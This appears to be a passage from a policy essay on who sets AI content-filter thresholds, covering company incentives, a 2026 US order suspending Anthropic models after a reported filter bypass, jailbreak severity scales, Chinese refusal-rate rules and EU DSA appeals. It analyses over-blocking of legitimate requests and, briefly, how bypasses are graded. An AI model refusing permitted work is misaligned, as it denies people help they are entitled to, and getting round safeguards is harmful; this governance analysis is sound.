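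Incentives affect which errors a company tries hardest to avoid. If a chatbot helps a killer, its maker faces lawsuits and bad publicity. If a filter wrongly blocks a nurse, the nurse suffers most of the harm and the company gets at most a complaint. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a parallel from American criminal justice, where law enforcement largely drove the adoption of new technical systems, which led to an intense focus on eliminating false negatives.

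The threshold formula shows how much this can matter. If the company bears a share a of the cost of a wrongful block and a share b of the cost of a miss, the threshold that suits the company is

a × C_FP / (a × C_FP + b × C_FN)

Suppose a miss does four times as much harm as a wrongful block. An operator who counted harm to everyone equally would block requests with more than a 20% chance of being forbidden. A company that bears all the harm from misses but only a tenth of the harm from wrongful blocks would do best to block requests with more than about a 2.4% chance. It would block a request with a 5% chance of being forbidden, even though letting it through would be better for people as a whole.

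A company can also have reason to block too little. Customers who meet too many blocks cancel their subscriptions, while the people harmed by a miss may not be customers at all. If the company bears all the harm from wrongful blocks but only a tenth of the harm from misses, its best threshold for blocking rises from 20% to about 71%. This shift depends only on the ratio between the two shares, so a company that bore half of each harm would still choose 20%.

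Companies don't always block too much. Most of the 19 guardrails that Kang and colleagues tested leaned towards missing harmful content rather than blocking harmless content, and Meta deliberately loosened its thresholds in 2025. Companies' incentives better predict whose complaints will count. Programmers who pay for a model and can switch to a rival strongly influence its filters, while a teenager in a library has almost no influence because the library is the customer. Under the Children's Internet Protection Act, a library could lose federal money for having no filter but not for having one that was too strict.

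### Private governors

Much of the rule-making for online speech has moved to private companies. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) studies how platforms such as Facebook write and enforce rules on what people may post. The law blog Balkinization (2018) explains why American law leaves these companies so free. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, restricts the government and not private firms, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms broad immunity from liability for what their users post. The platforms nevertheless built intricate systems of rules, and came to do work like a government's without elections or constitutional limits.

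AI companies have much of the same freedom to refuse requests. They probably face more legal risk when they let something harmful through, because Section 230 covers material from users and may not cover answers their own models write. In the formula, this raises the company's share of the cost of misses, which gives it a reason to make its filters stricter.

Even when an outside body examines a platform's decisions, it often examines them one at a time. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, describes a shift from treating each post as a question of individual rights to balancing interests across a whole system. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that regulation has not caught up. Regulators tend to picture moderation as a kind of court that applies rules to one post after another, so they demand more appeals. Douek wants them to look instead at the decisions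 companies make before any particular case arises.

Filters strongly support this argument. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million requests, a reviewer could reverse all 99,990 wrongful flags without asking whether a 1% error rate was acceptable. No individual request contains the information needed to answer that. A single case can still lead to changes in a filter, as the breast cancer post did for Meta's nudity classifier.

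### Whose choice is it when a model decides?

In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. It sent the cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling. But the majority said that, on the evidence so far, the editorial judgements behind feeds such as Facebook's were protected speech, and that Texas could not interfere with them just because it wanted a different mix of messages.

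Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority and wrote that if people at a company decide to remove posts supporting a certain candidate, the First Amendment protects that decision, even if an algorithm they build does most of the deleting. But she asked whether any human being has chosen which views to exclude if the owners "hand the reins to an AI tool", simply ask it to remove hateful content, and leave a language model to work out what counts as hateful. Barrett left the question open, but said that technology may weaken the connection between a removal and a person's right to decide what to express.

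Critics dispute that the question deserves much attention. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, another law blog, criticizes the concurrence for discussing issues outside the case. Barthold, in *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, calls her reasoning "wholly wrong" and argues that the First Amendment protects algorithms and AI. One can also reply that picking an AI tool is a choice, just as hiring an editor is for a newspaper's owner.

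That reply works better for some filters than others. Anthropic's staff were close to Barrett's first example when they rewrote the biology filter's rules. A deployer who switches on a vendor's "hate" category without reading the definition is closer to the second, though the newspaper owner can at least ask the editor why a letter didn't appear.

Barrett's question also makes it risky for American companies to use the common excuse that the model was to blame for a removal, because this may weaken their claim to constitutional protection. If a company instead claims the removal as its own editorial judgement, it can hardly deny responsibility for it. But the question concerns only what the government may regulate, so even if courts decide that every AI removal is the company's protected speech, the company won't have to explain any of them.

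### Are filters just product decisions?

Many people would say that there is nothing here to explain, because a filter is a feature of a product. A company that sells a model may decide what the model will discuss without the public's permission, just as a bookshop chooses its stock and a newspaper chooses which letters to print. Unlike a law, which binds everyone in the country and which the police enforce, a filter affects only people who use the product, and anyone it blocks can rephrase the question or open a rival's chatbot. On this view, calling the people who tune the filter "policymakers" makes an ordinary business decision sound like an act of government.

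Defenders of this view can also point out that Anthropic dropped its hidden safeguard a day after launch because of public criticism. By contrast, the programmers of Colorado's benefits system took almost two years to correct the cancer rule after a newspaper reported it, even though the system was subject to statutes, auditors and courts. Formal accountability might slow companies down when they should be fixing mistakes. It might also give governments a way to control what people can read, which is the danger the *Moody* majority had in mind. Goldman (2024), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the majority opinion "a rousing celebration of the First Amendment online".

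Much of this view is right. Companies have wide freedom to set terms for their own products, and "policymaker" overstates the role of someone who adjusts the filter on a small service with many rivals. The argument that the market disciplines companies is weaker, because it depends on customers who can see what a filter does and go elsewhere. Pupils and library patrons usually can't choose another filter. Switching chatbots doesn't help a user whom a company has already reported to the police, and the victim of an attack may never have been a customer. Even customers who can switch may gain little if the rival product uses the same guardrail model or list of harms.

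Public criticism works quickly when the mistake is easy to understand and embarrassing, as with "What is protein?". It is much less likely to change a filter setting that affects a few thousand people who don't know about one another. Even when it works, it provides only weak accountability in Bovens's sense.

The comparison with a bookshop also assumes that a bookseller picked the stock. It defends Anthropic's launch settings for Fable 5, which people at the company chose and were willing to justify. It is a much weaker defence of the tutoring company's filter, because nobody there decided that pupils shouldn't ask about Hamlet. The company may be entitled to make that rule, but someone there would first have to learn that the filter already enforces it.

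## Who is entitled to decide how strict a filter is?

Suppose someone at the tutoring company does open the settings page and finds that the filter blocks essays about Hamlet. The company could loosen it, but others also have a claim to decide. The vendor built the filter, the pupils have to work within its limits, and a legislature may have views on what chatbots tell children about suicide. The table compares seven parties that might decide.

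| Candidate | Legal authority | Knowledge of the risk | Stake in the errors | Who can challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Owns the model and sets its terms of use | Knows the model and the attacks on it best | Takes the blame for misses, hears little about wrongful blocks | Customers, the press, sometimes courts |
| Deployer | Controls its own service, within the developer's terms | Knows its users but rarely the classifier | Can lose customers over either error | Its customers, if they notice |
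| User | Controls their own account, within limits others set | Knows their own purpose | Suffers the wrongful blocks, while misses may hurt other people | Hardly anyone |
| Legislature | Can bind everyone, within the constitution | Relies on witnesses and advisers | Answers to voters who suffer either error | Voters and courts |
| Executive agency | Has only the powers the law gives it | Can test models and may hold secret intelligence | Gets more blame for an attack than for wrongful blocks | Courts and the legislature, if it gives reasons |
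| Court | Can rule only on cases people bring | Sees the evidence the parties supply | None, by design | Higher courts |
| Public panel | None, unless a company or government agrees to follow it | Learns from briefings | Members may suffer either error | Usually nobody |

No candidate does well on every criterion. The developer knows the most but has lopsided incentives. Legislators can weigh both errors on everyone's behalf, but few of them could explain what a classifier score means. An agency can act overnight, which is useful when an attack is spreading but worrying at other times.

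Who should decide depends largely on who gets hurt when the filter misses something. If a novelist wants help with a violent scene, a miss harms hardly anyone else, so the novelist has the best claim to choose. A child can't be expected to weigh the risks of reading about suicide, so the school or tutoring company has a better claim than either the child or a vendor that has never met the child. When a miss could help somebody attack a hospital's computers, the victims are strangers who never agreed to the product's terms. Neither the developer nor its customers can accept that risk for them, which is the usual reason for having a law. But this argument needs a limit, because a government can claim that almost any opinion harms strangers.

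### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company and barred it from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone within hours.

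The order also affected companies that had built products on Fable. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that these companies could lose service even if all their staff were American. It described the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's filters. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was and what had happened before the letter. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model and had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer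 model over safety". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another official blamed the company's "recklessness".

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said that other public models already had the abilities it exposed. It said officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model, because every known safeguard has gaps of this kind.

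The government's legal authority was plausible but uncertain. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement without public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. But export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to them. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog casts doubt on whether access to a model counts as the "release" of controlled technology. Users lost the models before any court could consider the question.

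### What ended it

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which quoted the new letter, called the original order of 12 June part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". Wingrove and Metz (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. They also reported that OpenAI, which had received no such order, had agreed to offer its new GPT-5.6 first to partners the government approved.

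The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, "working closely with the government". In the company's tests, the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Some of the 60% fall in interventions that the company reported in September may have come from undoing this tightening.

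By its own account, Anthropic accepted more wrongful blocks to close a bypass it considered minor. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. A programmer whose debugging question went to Opus in July could therefore blame either Anthropic or the department, and each could have blamed the other. No official is publicly known to have told Anthropic how many wrongful blocks would be acceptable.

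*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions of the approval, citing a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet the conditions.

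### Accountability in one direction

Anthropic had to answer to the Commerce Department, which could question it, judge its filter and impose a severe consequence. The episode therefore fits Bovens's definition of accountability better than most cases involving filters. But the department explained little of its own conduct. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observed that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis.

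In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick what standards and evidence the department had used (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models in the same way, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could return.

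A month later Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, faced similar questions at a House hearing. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm with the White House, but insisted that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement, which was a real threat because the bureau wanted its enforcement budget raised from $122 million to $301 million.

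Kessler said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing office, assesses models for the department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new filters and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the evaluation behind the order needs more explanation, though a strong filter can still have one serious weakness.

The government has a reasonable defence. Public rule-making takes months, which is too slow when a bypass can spread in a day. Officials say they asked the company first, and they may have had intelligence they couldn't share. Anthropic had also spent months telling the public how dangerous this class of model was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher who mocked the company for describing its product "as a munition in every press release" and then being surprised that a government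 believed it.

Those are good reasons for acting quickly and for keeping the details of the bypass secret, but they don't explain why the department couldn't publish the standard it had applied after the danger had passed. Without that standard, outsiders can't rule out that the government was targeting Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March after a contract dispute, and Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the same administration, wrote on X, in a post Kahn quoted, that it was impossible to tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

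Most people who lost access to the model had no way to challenge the decision. Americans could at least complain to a member of Congress, but Fable's users in Europe had no vote in the matter. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch".

### Grading a bypass

Part of the June dispute arose because there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a bypass. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

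Assessors would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors may raise if they think it understates the danger but may never lower. A bypass that gives attackers nothing new is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

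Because the scale compares a model with whatever else is available, the same bypass can become less serious over time. Anthropic gives the example of a model tricked into finding the software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021, when, it assumes, no other tool could have found it. The same trick would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic described a similar principle for its hacking filter. The company aimed to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find, and to allow it to find many of the rest. A rival company can therefore change what Fable's filter ought to permit by releasing a stronger model.

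The scale might not have prevented the June dispute. On Anthropic's account, the bypass gave attackers nothing new and would have scored CJS-0, while Sacks thought it was grave. Both could have used the scale and still disagreed, but they would have known that they were arguing about its first question, which tests can help answer.

The companies drafting the scale have an interest in the result. Microsoft, Google and Amazon make models that it could be used to grade, and Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic. The rule against lowering a score gives some protection against leniency. Anthropic has asked universities, civil society groups and governments for comments, but the companies still control the wording.

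*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that studies national security, would give the job to the government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of bypasses, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and judge their severity. Their four questions would be similar, with one addition: whether a bypass works only for a single exchange or also while the model carries out a long task as an agent. The response would match the severity, from a simple repair to cutting off public access.

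This would have improved on what happened in June, mainly because officials would have tested rival models before singling out one company. But the scales that CNAS and Anthropic propose measure only the harm a bypass could do and leave out the harm done by fixing it. Officials could grade a bypass accurately and still demand a fix that wrongly blocks a hundred thousand programmers.

### A state that publishes its error rates

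China's government has set numerical limits on both kinds of error. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, requires companies to build two banks of at least 500 test questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The company then draws at least 300 questions at random from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first bank and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second.

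The questions to refuse must cover 17 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include terrorism, pornography and ethnic hatred, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the country's image. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, such as by sex, age or health. The questions to answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, plus gender, age, occupation and health.

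The national standard that followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the percentages but moves them into an appendix of reference methods. The main text only requires services to refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to draw out illegal or "unhealthy" material, and to answer everything else. The standard also gives companies more freedom over penalties. In 2024 the committee told them to take measures such as suspending service after three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day. Now each company chooses how many forbidden inputs trigger such measures and must announce the number.

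This is more open in one respect than anything American companies have offered, because a Chinese user can look up the largest share of legitimate test questions that a model may refuse. Anthropic has never published a comparable figure for Fable. The 5% ceiling is loose, though, since it equals the rate at which the strictest of the invented settings described earlier flagged harmless requests. A real service would probably refuse a much smaller share of requests, because most of them don't involve the sensitive subjects that the test questions concentrate on.

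The percentages also constrain the company less than they seem to, because the company writes the questions. It needs only 20 questions on each of the 13 subjects that the model should discuss, or 260 in all, so the other 240 could be easy ones, such as questions about rivers. The company also decides which bank a difficult question belongs in. Whether China should hold multi-party elections is a question about its political system, which the model should be able to discuss, but a cautious company might classify it as incitement to overthrow that system. The published rate can therefore stay at 5% while the range of permitted questions shrinks.

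A known threshold set by a lawful authority can still lack legitimacy. The Chinese state wrote rules that protect it from criticism, so it had a stake in the result. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) reports that a draft was open for public comment until 22 July 2024. But government institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek drafted the final text, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and citizens can't vote out the officials who issued it. German voters, by contrast, can remove the legislators who chose 15 seconds as the limit for a film clip. Both rules are precise and public, but they differ in who can contest them and whether people can safely say they are wrong.

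### Proposals for a law

In the summer of 2026, American policy on releasing powerful models still depended largely on developers' cooperation. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked what would make the next company take part. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That threat makes the scheme voluntary mostly in name, and no legislature has decided when officials may carry it out.

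Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find the risk unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. After the order, the company asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and later for rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should set standards and a defined process if the federal government intends to switch models on and off.

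Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlines a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training as well as releases, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

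Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, for instance by supporting tests that a rich company can afford and a small rival can't. Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing before the June order.

The charge deserves an answer, since compulsory testing and resident evaluators would cost a start-up proportionally more than a company valued at over $900 billion. But Anthropic had also just lost its best model for more than two weeks under an order with no published standard. Any company in that position would want predictable rules, whether or not they hurt its competitors. The details of a bill, such as whether it exempts small developers and who chooses the testers, would show which motive had shaped it more. Capture seems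 most likely in the severity scale, because if Congress enacted it unchanged, four of the industry's largest companies would have drafted the test for when the government may act against them.

These proposals cover whether a company may train or release a model, but not how many harmless questions its filter may block. A regulator that can stop a release but has no duty to count wrongful blocks would push every filter to be stricter, as the Commerce Department did in June. China's standard at least limits both wrongful blocks and failures to block harmful questions. A democratic legislature could do the same without China's list of forbidden opinions. For a few grave harms, it could set a maximum rate for each kind of error and have someone other than the company write the test questions.

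### Asking the public

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, questioned 166 specialists in autumn 2024 about a related decision: setting thresholds for whole models, such as the level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The specialists generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set these thresholds alone, and that conflicts of interest were a serious problem, since a company might understate a risk to stay below a threshold. Such a threshold can determine whether a model needs a filter, but not the score at which the filter should block a question about vaccines. Someone could sensibly want a government to set the threshold and a school to set the score.

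Members of the public have helped write a model's rules at least once. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About half of the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes than the other model and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

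The public's choices changed a model's behaviour a little without making it less capable, which answers the worry that amateurs would ruin it. But Anthropic decided to hold the vote and chose afterwards which principle to keep. The participants also voted on general statements, and people who agree that a chatbot should avoid harm may disagree sharply about where to set a filter's threshold.

A panel could take on the harder question. Its members would need to see a table like the earlier one, in which catching 40 more harmful requests meant flagging 400,000 more harmless ones. That table used invented settings, and the panel would need real error rates, which the developers have mostly not published. It would also need to hear from a security expert and a few people the filter had blocked. Members wouldn't need to understand how the classifier works, any more than jurors need to be pathologists.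 Somebody with authority over the filter would have to promise to follow the panel's answer or explain in public why not.

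## Do notice, explanation and appeal keep filters in check?

Remedies that come after a decision work only if the person affected learns that a filter acted, gets a reason they can answer, and then has someone reconsider the case. To reduce similar mistakes, someone must then change the setting that caused this one. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires many online services to provide the first three steps, so it is the source of much of the evidence on how well they work.

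### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Under the final text, published by the Council of the EU, a service's duties depend on what it does with users' material.

| Article | Services it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediary services | Describe moderation rules and tools, including algorithms, in the terms of use, and apply them with regard for users' rights |
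| 17 | Hosting services, which store what users provide | Give a specific reason for restricting a user's content or account, and disclose any automation |
| 20 | Online platforms, which also spread users' material to the public | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and not decide them by software alone |
| 21 | Online platforms | Cooperate in good faith with an independent dispute body that the user chooses |

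Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21, so the tutoring company probably wouldn't have to offer its pupils a complaints system or outside review.

Article 14 also requires companies to tell users about significant changes to their terms. But a company could argue that this doesn't cover lower thresholds like the ones Meta set in October 2023, since the terms stayed the same.

Appeals under the DSA mostly test whether a company followed its own rules. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms, and the rest dealt with content reported as illegal. A user can therefore win by showing that a post complied with the written policy, but has no obvious way to argue that the threshold is too strict.

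### Finding out, and finding out why

Platforms must also send the reasons they give users to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted 3.8 billion of them from the previous 180 days, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. That percentage is a poor measure of how platforms moderate speech, because a few marketplaces dominate the total. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, an independent analysis of the records, found that Google Shopping alone accounts for hundreds of millions of removed product listings a month. Automation is much more common on TikTok. Social Media Today reports that the company removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

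*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with eight platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The two often did not match. X reported taking about 21 million actions on its own initiative to enforce its terms, but the database contained none of them. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions outside advertising but had filed reasons for about 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of automation but labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated.

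When a record is missing, outsiders can't check whether the user got a reason, since the platform may have sent one privately. If Facebook gave users the same information it gave the database, it never told any of them that software alone had made the decision.

The reasons users do receive can be too vague to answer. The most common violation in the database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The German civil rights group GFF has complained that YouTube often fails to give more detail when users ask, or is slow to do so. Even a reason that complies with Article 17 needn't include a confidence score or threshold, so a user can learn that software removed a post but not whether the score was 51% or 99%.

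The right to a reason also belongs only to the person who provided the material, not to those who might have read it. Someone who searches for information about a disease isn't told that a platform has hidden a useful post. Most chatbot users are in the same position. A right of appeal would not have helped the people affected by Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

### What a reversal rate measures

Users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. This greatly benefited the people who got their posts or accounts back. But as with YouTube's appeals in 2020, the reversal rate doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong.

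Suppose a share e of a platform's restrictions are wrong and reviewers always reach the right answer. Suppose also that wrongly restricted users are k times as likely to appeal as everyone else. The share of appeals that succeed is then

k × e / (k × e + 1 − e)

The same 30% success rate is consistent with very different error rates, depending on k.

| Wrongly restricted users' likelihood of appealing, compared with others' | Share of all restrictions that are wrong |
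|---|---|
| Half as likely | 46% |
| Equally likely | 30% |
| 10 times as likely | 4% |
| 50 times as likely | 0.8% |

Innocent users probably appeal more, which would make k greater than 1. But k falls when spammers routinely appeal every removal, or when innocent users tend not to notice a restriction. A platform could even lower its reversal rate by making its notices harder to understand, if this mainly discouraged people with good cases.

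Measuring how often a filter is wrong requires checking decisions that nobody appealed. The DSA requires companies to publish indicators of their software's accuracy, and Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures. Facebook reported that 96% of its software's flags were right, which would fit a 30% reversal rate if k were about 10. It also reported that the software caught only 52% of violations.

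YouTube reported that its moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate, although its software caught only 0.15% of violations. Both figures can be true if about 1.1% of the content broke the rules, because software that flagged nothing would then be right 98.9% of the time. YouTube may have measured something unusual, since it reported catching more than 99.9% of violations in advertisements. Either way, the accuracy figure doesn't show how well the filter works.

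### Taking the dispute outside the company

If a public platform in the EU leaves up a post that someone reported, that person has the same right to complain as someone whose post the platform removed, and can take the dispute to an outside body.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026 at one of the nine such bodies. The centre reviewed more than 2,100 decisions to leave a post up and disagreed with the platform in 63% of them. It disagreed with 52% of the removals it reviewed. The Slovak group digiQ brought cases about hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms had not assessed at all. The centre ruled against the platforms in 84% of the digiQ cases it could review.

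In most cases, however, the centre never saw the evidence.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Disagreed after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Ruled for the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of decisions if defaults are counted, but the more meaningful figure is 59%, their success rate when somebody looked at the content. Users with suspended accounts fared worst. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes the centre received over suspensions on Facebook and Instagram.

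Winning a dispute may not change anything, because these rulings aren't binding. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that TikTok handled content the way User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, thought it should close to 90% of the time, while Meta did so about 13% of the time. Complainants eventually got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases but in fewer than 7% of Meta's. This difference suggests that the law leaves compliance largely to each platform's goodwill.

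Some of the article's contributors work for User Rights, and the rest work for a company that sells moderation software. Users choose the dispute body and platforms pay its fees, so a body has some reason to please users. These interests are a reason for caution about the reversal rates, but they don't explain why Meta sent so little content for review.

### Does a successful appeal change the filter?

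When a complaint succeeds, Article 20 requires the platform to reverse its decision. It doesn't require anyone to find out why the filter made the mistake or to look for other people it affected.

In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026) argues that outside rulings can still improve the system because they reveal patterns. The largest platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to fundamental rights, and the DSA lists acting on dispute bodies' rulings as one way to do so. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, so the argument is partly a defence of its work. But so far, the centre has sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from digiQ and two similar groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

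Meta has committed to obeying its Oversight Board's ruling on a single post unless doing so would break the law. The Board's recommendations about policies and software don't bind Meta, which only has to respond to them publicly. By the Board's count in December 2025, Meta had acted on about 75% of more than 300 recommendations. That is a high rate for an adviser without legal powers, but a clearer notice to users counts the same as a major change to a classifier.

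The case of a Colombian cartoon shows what the Oversight Board can add to ordinary appeals. A human reviewer at Meta wrongly put the cartoon, which depicted police violence, into a matching bank, and the software then removed copies wherever people posted them. The Board found that 215 users had appealed and 98% of them had won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank, so the software kept removing it from other people's pages. Meta took it out only when the Board chose the case.

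Meta has also changed some of its software at the Board's suggestion. It improved its detection of breast cancer posts, and it now warns people when its software detects that a post they are about to publish may break the rules. In 12 weeks of 2023, more than 100 million posts triggered this warning. Users can then reword the post before the software removes it, but the warning doesn't change what the software counts as a violation.

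The Board's influence on thresholds is much weaker, as its decisions on the two videos from the Gaza war showed. The Board also sees few cases. In one, Meta did not add a faked nude image of an Indian public figure to a matching bank until the Board asked about it. Meta said it had added a similar image of an American because of media reports, and that there had been no such reports about the Indian case. A private person whose image gets neither press coverage nor the Board's attention would have to find and report each copy.

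### Which AI services are covered?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine", making it the first AI chatbot in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, where the threshold is 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing systemic risks, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

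These duties apply to the service as a whole and don't give a user the right to appeal a blocked question. Articles 20 and 21 cover online platforms and Article 17 covers hosting services, so users' individual rights depend on whether ChatGPT is either of those as well as a search engine.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) because it stores users' prompts as part of the conversations they return to. They also consider it an online platform for custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that paying users build and can publish for anyone to use, but not yet for ordinary chats, which it doesn't spread to the public. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) considers the DSA a poor fit for chatbots, because the law was designed for services that store or transmit other people's material,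 and a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model. It still favours applying the law to chatbots because the risk assessments would be useful.

If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, when OpenAI removes someone's public GPT, that person can demand a reason, complain and go to a dispute body. Someone whose account OpenAI closes for breaking its rules can at least demand a reason. A user whose question a filter blocks has the weakest claim. Article 17 covers suspending a service "in whole or in part", and one could argue that refusing to answer partly suspends the service, but that stretches the wording.

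If ChatGPT were classified as a hosting service, Article 18 would also require OpenAI to tell the police promptly when it becomes aware of information that creates a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. This sounds broader than OpenAI's own standard for reporting users, which is an "imminent and credible risk", so legislators may already have set a lower reporting threshold for chats in the EU.

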